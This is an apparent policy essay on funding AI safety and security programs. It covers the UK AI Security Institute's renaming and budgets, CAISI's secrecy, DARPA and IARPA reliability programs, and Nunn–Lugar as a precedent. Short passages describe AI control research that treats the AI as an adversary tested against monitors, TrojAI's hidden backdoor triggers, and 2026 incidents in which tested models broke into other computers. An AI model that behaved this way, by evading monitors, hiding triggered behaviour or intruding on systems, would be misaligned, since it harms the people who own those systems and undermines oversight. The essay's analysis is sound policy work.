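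Critch's *Conflationary Alliances* lists "safety", "alignment", "interpretability" and big-tent politics as possible examples of alliances that depend on an ambiguous word. Critch's main point is that such an alliance is under constant tension. Its members can work out what they each mean by the word, which makes their thinking clearer but may reveal that they want different things, or they can leave it ambiguous and stay on good terms. The political scientists who study coalition magnets treat ambiguity mostly as an asset. Critch adds that it gives members a reason to keep the word ambiguous, even when they badly need to know what it means.

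A broad label can lose support in a budget dispute. If an official proposes to cut "responsible AI", its defenders have to say which parts they would fight for, and an alliance that has avoided the question for years has no answer ready. The official's definition may then win by default. There is no direct evidence that this happened inside NIST's consortium, whose members' discussions aren't public, but it would explain how easily the words disappeared.

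Some people in AI safety think that conflationary alliances have already backfired under the Trump administration. Others say that most of their colleagues favor working with anyone who has a grievance against AI, because it strengthens the demands they share. A third group thinks that only drastic policies would be adequate, such as an international pause in developing the most advanced AI. They argue that politicians would agree to such policies only if they understood the danger accurately, and that talk of present harms gets in the way. They concede that they would feel differently about a useful, politically realistic policy that was already worked out and lacked only a large enough coalition. A bigger testing budget comes close to this, so their objection applies less to broad labels for appropriations than to broad coalitions for a treaty.

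Critch tries not to build an alliance on a conflated word unless he is willing to acknowledge the conflation openly. An AI program could do so in its funding request by listing the several things its supporters mean by "trustworthy". The list would make it easier for opponents to find the item they dislike, but also to remove only that item.

### Did the message polarize climate politics?

Advocates who fear that AI safety will become a partisan cause often cite climate change. Climate campaigners appealed to everyone by warning that the planet is in danger and that our children will have to live on it, but the issue still polarized American politics. The appeal that "nobody wants to die" may not keep AI safety bipartisan either.

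People who draw this lesson usually blame several things. Limits on carbon threatened particular industries, which spent decades and a lot of money presenting climate action as a left-wing project. The left also already liked the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements. And many activists took up other progressive causes, so Republicans who were open to persuasion about the climate came to associate it with causes they disliked.

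On the other reading, the threatened industries caused nearly all of the polarization. If so, better framing or more disciplined activists would have changed little. The ozone layer is a useful comparison because campaigners had a similarly universal message, but industry cooperated on a solution and the issue stayed largely out of party politics. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the evidence of ozone loss was also unusually clear, and replacing a few chemicals is far easier than replacing fossil fuels.

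Critics of the whole analogy point out that the right is divided on the environment. In Britain, nearly half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, favor climate action. On this view, AI might divide nationalists from internationalists instead of right from left.

The industry explanation seems stronger, and it is fairly good news for a testing budget. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements and can't regulate anyone, and OpenAI has asked for the center to get more money, so no company has much reason to spend decades discrediting it. The budget is still at risk indirectly, because many of the people who ask for testing money also want regulation, which some companies will fight. By 2025 the tech right had a $100 million political fund, Leading the Future, and Leicht mentioned rumors that it would target politicians aligned with AI safety. Opposition to the advocates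 could then extend to the testing budget, whatever its label, even though the budget threatens nobody.

### Should AI safety choose a side?

In 2026 people in the AI safety movement argued about which political allies to seek. One side wanted an alliance with the left, which already favors regulating AI. Its supporters complained that appeals to "beat China" encourage a race more than safety, and that people wary of the left had gone to work for AI companies and helped them compete. They also thought that disaster would most likely start with a few people using AI to gain extreme power, and that the left has more to offer on that subject.

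Their opponents replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam. Allies who doubt that the technology will work have little reason to fund research on the dangers of very capable AI. The opponents wanted to court both parties, and named Republicans who have voiced serious concern, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. Courting both parties is the more practical way to seek an appropriation, since spending bills normally need votes from both parties in the Senate.

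A third proposal was for AI safety advocates to keep quiet about other political issues. Its supporters accepted that regulating AI is unavoidably political. But they thought that voicing opinions on housing, immigration or the Middle East needlessly drove away people who might have listened about AI. They said an astronomer who had found an asteroid heading for Earth would be less believable if she also kept campaigning on zoning. Some colleagues disagreed because they see these problems as symptoms of one underlying failure to coordinate.

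In *A Coalition For The Future* (2025), Leicht worried that a broad pro-regulation coalition would absorb safety advocates, and suggested that they bargain with technology optimists instead. Under this bargain, Congress would pass federal safety rules for the most advanced models and override many state AI laws. Safety advocates and technology optimists disagree about a great deal, but both believe that AI will be enormously powerful, a belief that much of the left doesn't share.

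Advocates who follow the advice to avoid other causes in public can still end up with a program whose budget also funds other people's aims. For example, part of the new money in CAISI's current request would go to promoting AI "that protects free speech and American values". That phrase may sound as partisan to many Democrats as "equity" did to Cruz's staff. NIST listed that part separately from the money for rapid testing, so a new majority could remove it without cutting the testing.

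## Does a security label avoid the trade-off?

A security label might win money without broadening a program's aims. Politicians of all parties are used to voting for national security, so it should put off few of the people who control budgets. The label also sounds narrow, since a program against attacks and weapons has no obvious reason to pay for research on hiring software. If both points hold, advocates don't have to choose between a large program with mixed aims and a small one devoted to preventing catastrophe.

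Britain is the best test case. It kept its AI institute when the governing party changed, put "security" in the institute's name seven months later and has published the institute's planned budget up to 2030.

### How did "safety" become "security" in Britain?

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a task force on the most advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* links the founding to that summit, where world leaders concluded that powerful AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The British institute was therefore framed much more in terms of catastrophe at its start than CAISI was.

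*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, put both safety and security in the institute's scope. It said the institute should keep Britain and the world from being caught off guard by advances in AI. The institute also planned to study AI's effects on society, including bias.

Labour won the general election in July 2024. A month later Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of the institute's creators, left the civil service, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). That month, Labour ministers also shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had promised, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, but they kept the institute and, for the time being, its name.

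When the AI Security Institute got its new name on February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse. But ministers were still appealing to more than one audience. In a statement to Parliament, Kyle's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) spoke both of defending "our democratic way of life" and of making citizens the first to benefit from a new era of prosperity.

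The security label may have been aimed partly at Washington. Three days before the British institute adopted it, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, and the Trump administration was already hostile to work on bias and misinformation. The institute depends on American companies for early access to their models, so it had reason to avoid a dispute over that work. Ministers haven't given this as their motive, though.

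Dropping bias and free speech increased the share of the institute's work that was relevant to someone who cares only about catastrophe. People who had supported the institute because of its work on society lost out. AI Now, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, also criticized the renaming in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). It objected to the institute's partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory and warned that using advanced AI for defense creates security risks of its own, because the systems are open to cyberattack.

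### What has the British institute received?

Sunak's government promised to maintain the task force's 2024/25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. DSIT (2025) published firm plans under Labour.

| Period | Name | Planned public money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | £100 million to start |
| 2025/26 | AI Security Institute | £66 million |
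| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, £240 million in all |
| Announced October 2026 | AI Security Institute | An additional £120 million |

At the exchange rate of late 2026, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's annual allocation.

The first settlement after the renaming was £60 million a year, which DSIT described as enough to "maintain current operations". It was 9 percent below the 2025/26 figure, and a flat sum buys less each year as prices rise. Over the same period, DSIT planned to raise funding for the National Measurement System, which looks after the country's measurement standards, from £130 million to £145 million. It also planned to raise the budget of ARIA, an agency that backs high-risk research, from £184 million to £400 million. That year's plans show no sign that the word "security" attracted extra money.

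Although the institute has a narrow name, the Treasury was funding it through a very broad program, not a security program. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's plan for using AI to promote growth.

The additional £120 million is much better evidence that ministers wanted the institute to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives it as a total, not a yearly amount. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year.

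But the label was already 20 months old by then. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the announcement alongside the 2026 security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. After AI systems had broken into other people's computers, ministers might have given the institute £120 million even under its old name.

### Did the new name keep the institute alive?

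The security label can't explain why the institute survived the change of government, because it didn't yet have the label. For seven months Labour ministers paid for an "AI Safety Institute" that their opponents had created. They were willing to cancel Conservative AI projects and shelved the supercomputer, although it would have cost £800 million, more than 12 times the institute's 2025/26 budget. Ministers also set the department's overall 2025/26 budget in October 2024, before the renaming, so the new name could have helped only with later decisions.

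Sunak's support explains more. He gave the task force £100 million before it had published anything, and a summit where it could introduce itself to other governments and the AI companies. He couldn't protect the institute after losing the election, but by then it had staff and working relationships that a new minister would have lost by closing it.

The parliamentary system also helped. British ministers write the budget and normally have a majority to pass it, so the institute needs the support of only a few of them. CAISI's supporters have to satisfy the White House, appropriators and 60 senators. An inoffensive label therefore matters less in Britain, where fewer people can object. But the same system gives the institute little protection. It is a directorate of DSIT, so a hostile minister could close it without asking Parliament to repeal anything.

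The institute has also recruited more than 100 technical people, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, wrote about the job in *Reflections on AISI* when leaving for family reasons in 2026. Within days of arriving, Irving was checking the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Irving thought friction with the rest of government had lessened over the years because officials who used their freedom to get results tended to gain more freedom.

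Irving is not a neutral witness, since he helped run the institute and is eager to recruit a successor. Still, his account explains better than the label does why ministers who inherited the institute would want to keep paying for it. The early money paid for staff who made themselves useful. The name probably mattered most in foreign relations, because an institute that tested for "bias" could have had trouble with an American administration that was trying to get rid of the word.

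### What happened to work on loss of control?

The institute would be a poor example of avoiding the trade-off if it had kept its money by giving up research on AI systems that escape human control.

The institute still studies loss of control. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give it regulatory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the government's answer. Baroness Lloyd of Effra said the institute studies cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, "and risks from autonomous systems". The last item is a very mild description of loss of control.

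The best evidence is the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The AI Security Institute launched it with more than £15 million on July 30, 2025, five months after the renaming. By February 2026 it had over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round paid for about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. The institute also ran a fund that better matched its new name. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund for research on subjects such as AI misuse and protecting critical systems, with grants of up to £200,000. The Alignment Project therefore had more than five times as much money as the security fund.

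Some of that money came from outside the institute. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Canadian and Australian public bodies, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders among the fund's backers. If all the money except OpenAI's had come from the institute's 2025/26 budget, alignment grants would have taken up about a third of that budget. The true share must be lower, though it excludes spending on the institute's own researchers.

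Officials described this work differently to researchers and to the public. In its notice to applicants, the AI Security Institute asked how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even when the systems are trying to do so. This describes a loss of control in the language of defense. When ministers announced the grants to the public, they talked about trust. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called lack of trust one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". The press release promised shorter waits for medical scans. So the institute's program most focused on catastrophic risk had a security label for researchers and a broader one for voters, and neither seems to have changed what the grants were for.

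The fund's future is less certain. In February ministers said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Some of the people who ran the fund have also left. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* announces a new nonprofit alignment organization led by Irving, with Alex Holness-Tofts, Jacob Pfau and other researchers from the institute's alignment team. The organization hopes to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million, more than the institute's annual budget.

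The founders argued that alignment theory needs a large organization of its own, and they explained their independence mainly as independence from AI companies. They didn't attribute these departures to the security label. The departures still show that a program can lose capacity for its original aim without any change in name, mandate or budget. Whether the institute uses some of its extra £120 million to rebuild the team will be better evidence of its priorities than the renaming was.

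### Is "security" really a narrow label?

The October 2026 budget suggests that it isn't. The Treasury listed four investments under the heading "AI Security".

| Investment | Amount |
|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Center for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million |

The institute gets 29 percent of the £415 million. The rest goes to defending against biological and cyber threats, often with AI. The biosecurity initiative, the largest item, includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. Both could save many lives in a pandemic, but neither is research on making AI systems safe.

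The headline totals were broader still. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the package at around £600 million, and Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, counted more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. The institute's share is a fifth of the first figure and about a sixth of the second. The package also included money for chip design and for investing in British AI companies, which ministers justified partly on national security grounds because it would reduce dependence on other countries. Most of the £700 million was therefore for things other than what an advocate of "AI security" funding would have campaigned for.

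A "security" label excludes some subjects that "trustworthy" covers, notably bias. But it also covers others, such as defense contracts and support for domestic industry, whose supporters are much richer and better organized. Advocates for catastrophe research could end up competing with makers of cyber defenses instead of fairness researchers, which isn't obviously an improvement.

The label also suits some dangers better than others. According to Irving, the institute's work changes as risks become less familiar. With misuse, such as someone asking a model for help with a biological weapon, AI developers agree on the threat and have built defenses, so the institute can focus on trying to break them. But people disagree about whether loss of control is plausible at all. When the institute began its research on AI control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy system can do), no developer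 had defenses to test, so the researchers had to invent some and then attack them in games between two teams.

In these games, the AI system itself is the enemy, which turned loss of control into a security problem. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun using the kind of monitors this research studies. Alignment is harder to describe as a security problem because it aims for a system that never tries to attack anyone. Officials trained to look for a hostile actor may wonder which enemy the money is meant to defeat.

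### What do US defense and intelligence agencies pay for?

American defense and intelligence agencies were funding research on AI reliability years before the Commerce Department had a testing center. The main funders are DARPA, which pays for high-risk research for the Defense Department, and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. Most of the work they fund starts from the threat of an enemy.

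| Program | Agency | Problem | Main source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | DARPA | Inputs designed to fool an AI model | An attacker |
| TrojAI | IARPA | Hidden behavior planted in a model during training | An attacker |
| SABER | DARPA | Weaknesses of AI systems used in battle | An attacker |
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA | Failures of vehicles and aircraft that use machine learning | Error |
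| AI Quantified | DARPA | Predicting when an AI system will work and when it will fail | Error |

The first three deal with attacks. In a typical GARD problem, someone puts stickers on a road sign so that a vehicle's software misreads it. In a TrojAI problem, a model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that a saboteur chose. The other two deal with failures that can happen without an attacker, such as a drone crashing when the weather differs from its training data. None of the five was designed to study a capable AI system that works against its own operators.

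Some of these programs' methods could also help with loss of control, though only as a by-product. A researcher who can find a saboteur's hidden trigger may have a head start on finding hidden behavior that nobody planted. Assured Autonomy worked on monitors that detect when a machine is outside the conditions it can handle and switch it to a safer mode.

The Defense Department worries about losing control of weapons. Its directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the directive governs design and testing, and a weapon that fires at the wrong target is a much simpler problem than an AI system that conceals its plans.

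National security agencies can spend large sums on AI. In 2018 DARPA announced more than $2 billion over several years for a campaign called AI Next, about 200 times CAISI's annual budget. Reliability was only one of its themes, along with more capable AI for military use, so the total is a poor measure of spending on safety. IARPA's budget is classified, so advocates can't calculate what share of it is relevant to safety. This lack of information is the first drawback of putting AI safety under national security.

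DARPA's history also suggests that a security label doesn't guarantee lasting funding. GARD survived the change of party from President Trump to President Biden, but DARPA usually designs a program to run for only a few years. Although the agency's budget is secure, researchers have to find a new sponsor each time a program ends.

### Why did CAISI stop publishing?

CAISI is the clearest American example of these drawbacks, although the word "security" has never been in its name. Officials increasingly justified its testing by citing cyber and weapons threats, and in 2026 they began to manage it as a security office.

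In April 2026, the Commerce Department hired a director for the center and fired him within days. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage it, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarized a report by The Information. The officials were Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

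By June the administration had reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The center's second director had resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a story ABC News published in November.

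There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed report on how a model finds flaws in software could help an attacker, and a foreign rival could learn which American models are best at hacking. But an agency can withhold dangerous details and still publish its methods and general findings. The British institute has "security" in its name and still published its tests of Anthropic's Mythos model, which other governments and outside researchers then used. A security label doesn't automatically lead to secrecy, but it makes secrecy easier to defend, because an official can always say that publication would help an enemy, and nobody outside can check.

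The secrecy extends beyond test results. The center has a role in the administration's voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. In early November the administration declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head was helping manage the center.

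For advocates, the halt in publishing evaluations is worse than ordinary dilution. With published evaluations, an outsider could at least count how many dealt with dangerous abilities and how many compared American and Chinese models on everyday tasks. Without them, supporters can't tell whether the center spends all of its money on catastrophic risks or none. The halt also undermines the center's case for a larger budget, because NIST had asked Congress to judge the increase by the number of reports it published on advanced models.

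Secrecy makes political interference harder to detect. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions about dangers such as bioweapons, or that the center might soften its findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. But people would usually discover a change by comparing the published report with what the testers remembered, and they can't do that because there is no published report.

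Governments other than the Trump administration also direct research under a security label. Britain's Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI research, had worked on subjects including health and environmental sustainability since 2015. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025) reported that its chief executive, Jean Innes, was leaving after the government pressed it to concentrate on defense. The government funded much of the institute's work, so it understandably wanted a say in what the institute studied. An AI safety program that accepts security money takes on the same kind of sponsor. If the sponsor decides that the urgent threat is a foreign rival's progress, the program may end up helping its own side's AI developers move faster.

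### Could closeness to the White House help?

Some people who think the new arrangement will be good for CAISI told the Associated Press that bringing the center's staff closer to President Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted the change by showing that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

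This argument has some substance. A warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it sits in a Commerce Department inbox while the White House decides whether to intervene. In Britain, a prime minister's personal interest gave the country's institute money and access that a small office in a science agency would have struggled to get. For an advocate who cares about the next two years, a few testers who can reach the president's advisers may be more useful than many public reports.

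The argument about money is weaker. The administration had requested $27 million for the center months before the plan to move its officials, so the move can't have caused that request. Congress also makes the final decision, and members were already asking why they could no longer read the center's reports. Appropriators from the other party may be less willing to pay for an office that looks like part of the president's staff.

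The British comparison also does not hold for staffing and published work. Sunak's institute outlasted him because it had hired specialists into a permanent department and published work that the next government could use. CAISI is moving in the opposite direction, with no permanent director, three senior people who may be leaving for the White House, and most of its 2026 findings out of public view. The next president will inherit whatever remains at NIST, and may regard the people who went to the White House as part of the previous administration.

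The president's request for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027, will be the first budget written since Kratsios and Cairncross began helping to manage the center. A request well above $27 million would support the case for moving the center closer to the White House. Congress would still have to decide whether to pay for tests whose results it might not be able to see.

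## Which programs against catastrophe have kept their funding?

Two US programs have kept their public funding for decades even though their founders named the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. The Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction program began in 1991 as an effort to keep Soviet nuclear weapons from being lost, stolen or sold. Congress gave NASA's search for dangerous asteroids its first target in 1998. The survival of both programs suggests that talk of catastrophe doesn't always put appropriators off.

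Both are survivors, so they can't show how often such programs fail, and pandemic programs have had a harder time. They are more useful for working out what kept the money coming. The same six questions apply to each:

- Who championed the program?
- Which larger budget sheltered it?
- Could its supporters count its progress?
- Who received the contracts?
- Which event helped it?
- Did any industry stand to lose from it?

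### How did a failed Soviet aid plan pass within weeks?

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet leaders tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the country was breaking up, and it held 30,000 nuclear warheads and 40,000 metric tons of chemical weapons, according to NTI (2012), a nonprofit that Senator Sam Nunn later co-founded.

Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, led the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin led its House counterpart. That autumn they added $1 billion to the annual defense bill for humanitarian aid and help dismantling Soviet weapons, but they had to remove it a week later. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* describes opposition from both parties. Conservative Republicans disliked the plan, and Democratic leaders were accusing President George H. W. Bush of ignoring problems at home. A Democrat had just won an upset Senate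 election in Pennsylvania with that message. Bush offered "no objection" to the plan but wouldn't ask for it. Nunn said colleagues had told him privately that the plan was necessary but that their constituents wanted Congress to help Americans first.

Nunn planned to try again early the next year, but the Senate passed a new version before the end of November, by 86 votes to 8. Nunn now had a Republican partner, Richard Lugar of Indiana. They asked for $400 million instead of $1 billion, all for work on weapons, and called their measure the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act. They attached it to a bill implementing an arms control treaty. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, a critique of the program, concedes that even firm opponents of foreign aid saw the value of helping to secure these weapons.

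Nunn sought those votes with blunt warnings. He told the Senate that the world might be about to see "the greatest proliferation of nuclear weapons" in history, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Senator Robert Byrd called the matter one of "vital practical importance" in the debate, which the Federation of American Scientists has republished.

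The version with one aim passed after the version with two aims had failed, which is the opposite of what supporters of big-tent framing would expect. But the second version also cost less, had a sponsor from each party and came up for a vote when the Soviet Union was closer to collapse, and any of these differences could have been enough to get it passed.

### Why did the first money come out of the Pentagon's budget?

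The 1991 act allowed the Defense Department to transfer up to $400 million from its other accounts but provided no new money. Congress allowed another $400 million in transfers for fiscal 1993. Members who had just refused to send a billion dollars abroad could tell voters that the program added nothing to federal spending. That was probably the main attraction of using transfers, although Congress also had little time to write a new budget line for a fiscal year that had already begun.

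The arrangement made the money easy to approve but hard to spend, because officials using the transfer authority had to take the money from something else in the Pentagon's budget. The Bush administration thought it would be better spent on American defense programs. The administration spent less than $30 million in the first year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*. After three years the government had spent about a tenth of the $1.2 billion that Congress had made available, and its authority to spend $329 million had lapsed.

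Spending was slow partly because of reluctance and partly because American officials needed a legal agreement with each recipient country before work could start. Kazakhstan didn't sign one until December 1993. The Pentagon also initially used its slow standard contracting procedures. Spending sped up once the Clinton administration supported the program and set up a separate office for it. The program had its own appropriation from fiscal 1994.

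Congress attached few conditions to the first $400 million. It didn't say how to divide the money, but officials had to give 15 days' notice before committing any to a project. By fiscal 1995, members were approving or rejecting each area of work separately and asking for audits and multiyear plans. They also required the administration to certify that recipients met standards on arms control and weapons modernization. That requirement later held up the fiscal 2003 money until Congress let the president waive it.

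Through the program, the United States sent equipment and expertise instead of cash, and the Defense Department hired American companies to do most of the work. This gave supporters a good answer to anyone who called the program a gift to Russia.

### What happened after Republicans won Congress in 1994?

By 1994 Congress had also allowed the program to convert arms factories to civilian production, clean up former military bases and build housing for officers who had lost their posts. Some of this work served the program's original purpose. Defense Secretary William Perry said that several former Soviet republics had laws against disbanding a military unit until its retiring officers had somewhere to live, so they couldn't get rid of the missiles without housing for the officers.

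After Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, Congress banned spending on officers' housing and peacekeeping exercises in fiscal 1996. Some members said the housing money should go to American veterans. A year later Congress extended the ban to environmental cleanup, job retraining and factory conversion, and in fiscal 2000 it made the bans permanent.

But Congress kept paying for the weapons work. For fiscal 1996 it approved $300 million of the $371 million that President Clinton had requested from the defense budget, and put another $103 million into the State and Energy departments' budgets to continue projects begun under the program. From fiscal 1996 to 2001, Congress approved about $2.4 billion of the roughly $2.46 billion in defense money that Clinton requested for the program.

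The House usually wanted to spend less. For fiscal 1998 it approved $284.7 million, almost $100 million below the request, but the Senate insisted on the full amount and won. Lugar was still in the Senate to defend the program, and Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, had joined him. New Mexico has two of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so Domenici had a local reason to care about nuclear expertise. In 1996 he, Nunn and Lugar had persuaded Congress to add $94 million to the administration's request for securing weapons and materials.

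Opponents in the House mostly argued that the money allowed Russia to spend more on new weapons. In 1996, more than four years after the Soviet Union dissolved, Representative Duncan Hunter asked, "does it make sense for us to subsidize the Soviet Union". Other critics accepted the program's purpose but argued that particular projects didn't serve it. A House committee argued that Russia's chemical weapons were more of an environmental problem than a threat to Americans. In fiscal 2000 and 2001, Congress refused to fund a plant to destroy those weapons, but it approved $200.3 million for the plant in fiscal 2004.

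This attack was much more precise than the one on "trustworthy" AI in 2025, when officials removed "safety" and "fairness" in the same edit. Members of Congress could ban housing without affecting missiles because they already voted on each area separately. The program's purpose was also specific enough for opponents to say what didn't belong in it.

In 2001 it survived a change of president. Some officials in the new Bush administration doubted its value, and the president's first budget sharply cut plans for a related Energy Department program that secured nuclear material. After the attacks of September 11, Congress raised that program's funding from the requested $138.8 million to about $179 million, then added $120 million in emergency money. The administration's review of the work with Russia ended with a promise to expand some of it.

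### What did the program destroy?

Nunn–Lugar's managers could publish a scorecard. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces its final update, which covers the program through May 31, 2013.

| Item | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
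| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Nuclear air-to-surface missiles | 906 | 906 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 728 | 492 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes (sealed) | 194 | 194 |

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists about 4,128 metric tons of chemical agent destroyed. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left.

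These numbers were well suited to a budget hearing, but they overstate what anyone can prove. A "deactivated" warhead has not necessarily been dismantled, and critics pointed out that the program had never verified the dismantling of a single one. Its defenders replied that this had never been its aim. In 1995 the GAO found that the dismantlement aid delivered by then had generally had limited material impact. Russia had begun to scrap missiles under an arms control treaty before much American help arrived, and would have scrapped some without it.

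The Clinton administration had a reasonable reply, at least for the three smaller countries. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had agreed to give up their weapons but then hesitated, partly because of the cost. The promise of American money helped bring them back to the agreement, whether or not the money had arrived. A scorecard leaves out the value of that promise, and it overstates the program's effect by including weapons that Russia would have destroyed by itself. But the totals were concrete and rose every year, which mattered more for keeping the appropriation than these flaws did.

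### How did a nuclear program become mostly biological?

The 1991 act covered "other weapons" as well as nuclear and chemical ones, so biological work qualified from the start. The Soviet Union had left behind a large germ warfare complex whose scientists were no longer being paid. American officials gave them grants for civilian research, hoping they wouldn't sell their knowledge abroad. The National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020) traces how this effort grew into work on laboratory safety and disease surveillance in many countries.

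The program also expanded beyond the former Soviet Union. Congress first allowed this for fiscal 2004, with a $50 million limit and only for short projects, and lifted the short-project restriction in fiscal 2008. Meanwhile, the program's original work was ending. Russia let the main agreement on that work expire in June 2013, and in late 2014 it refused further American help securing weapons-grade material. By fiscal 2016, biological work made up nearly 60 percent of the Defense Department's request for the program.

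The pandemic strengthened the program's biological side. A Thai laboratory that the program supported was the first to detect the coronavirus outside China, according to AviationPros' *Congress Trims Funding for Pentagon 'Chem-Bio' Programs*. In three successive budgets, Presidents Trump and Biden requested less for biological threat reduction than Congress had provided the year before, and each time Congress gave it more. Its funding reached $235 million in fiscal 2023, two-thirds of the program's $351.6 million.

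| Fiscal year | Defense Department money for the program |
|---|---|
| 1992–1993 | Up to $400 million a year in transfers |
| 1994–1995 | $400 million a year |
| 1996–1998 | $300 million to $382 million a year |
| 1999–2004 | $403 million to $476 million a year |
| 2014 | $582 million |
| 2015–2016 | $365 million, then $359 million |
| 2021–2024 | $345 million to $360 million a year |
| 2026 | $283 million |
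| 2027, president's request | $221 million |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* on OpenOMB, a site that publishes White House budget documents. For fiscal 2022 the Biden administration requested $240 million, a third less than the year before, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Budget Cuts Threat Reduction Efforts*. Congress provided $344.8 million.

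Congress may not reverse the cut to the program this time. The Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book* explains the 22 percent cut as a way to match the new defense strategy and make allies pay more. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* accepts the lower figure. The Senate's defense bill was still a committee draft in mid-November 2026. Earlier in Trump's second term, Pentagon memos considered far deeper cuts and warned that any reduction would make it easier for adversaries to develop weapons of mass destruction, according to WIRED's *Pentagon Cuts Threaten Programs That Secure Loose Nukes*.

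Prices have more than doubled since 1992, so $221 million would buy roughly a quarter of what $400 million bought then. The program has survived for 35 years, but it arguably hasn't kept its funding over the last ten.

The program's turn to biology kept its aim of preventing mass death, though the share devoted to Soviet warheads has fallen to almost nothing. Much of the warhead work was finished, and Russia stopped the rest. A program with a task it can complete has to find another one or close. Progress on the new task is harder to measure, however. The 2013 scorecard lists 47 biological laboratories secured out of a planned 82, and a member of Congress can learn much less from that than from 33 scrapped submarines.

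The biological work also made the program politically vulnerable in a way the missile work never had. Russia has deliberately misread the program's laboratory safety projects to accuse Ukraine of running a secret weapons program with American support.

### Why did the asteroid search have a target but hardly any money?

In 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids and comets at least one kilometer wide, which are large enough to cause a global disaster. NASA met the 90 percent target, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor*.

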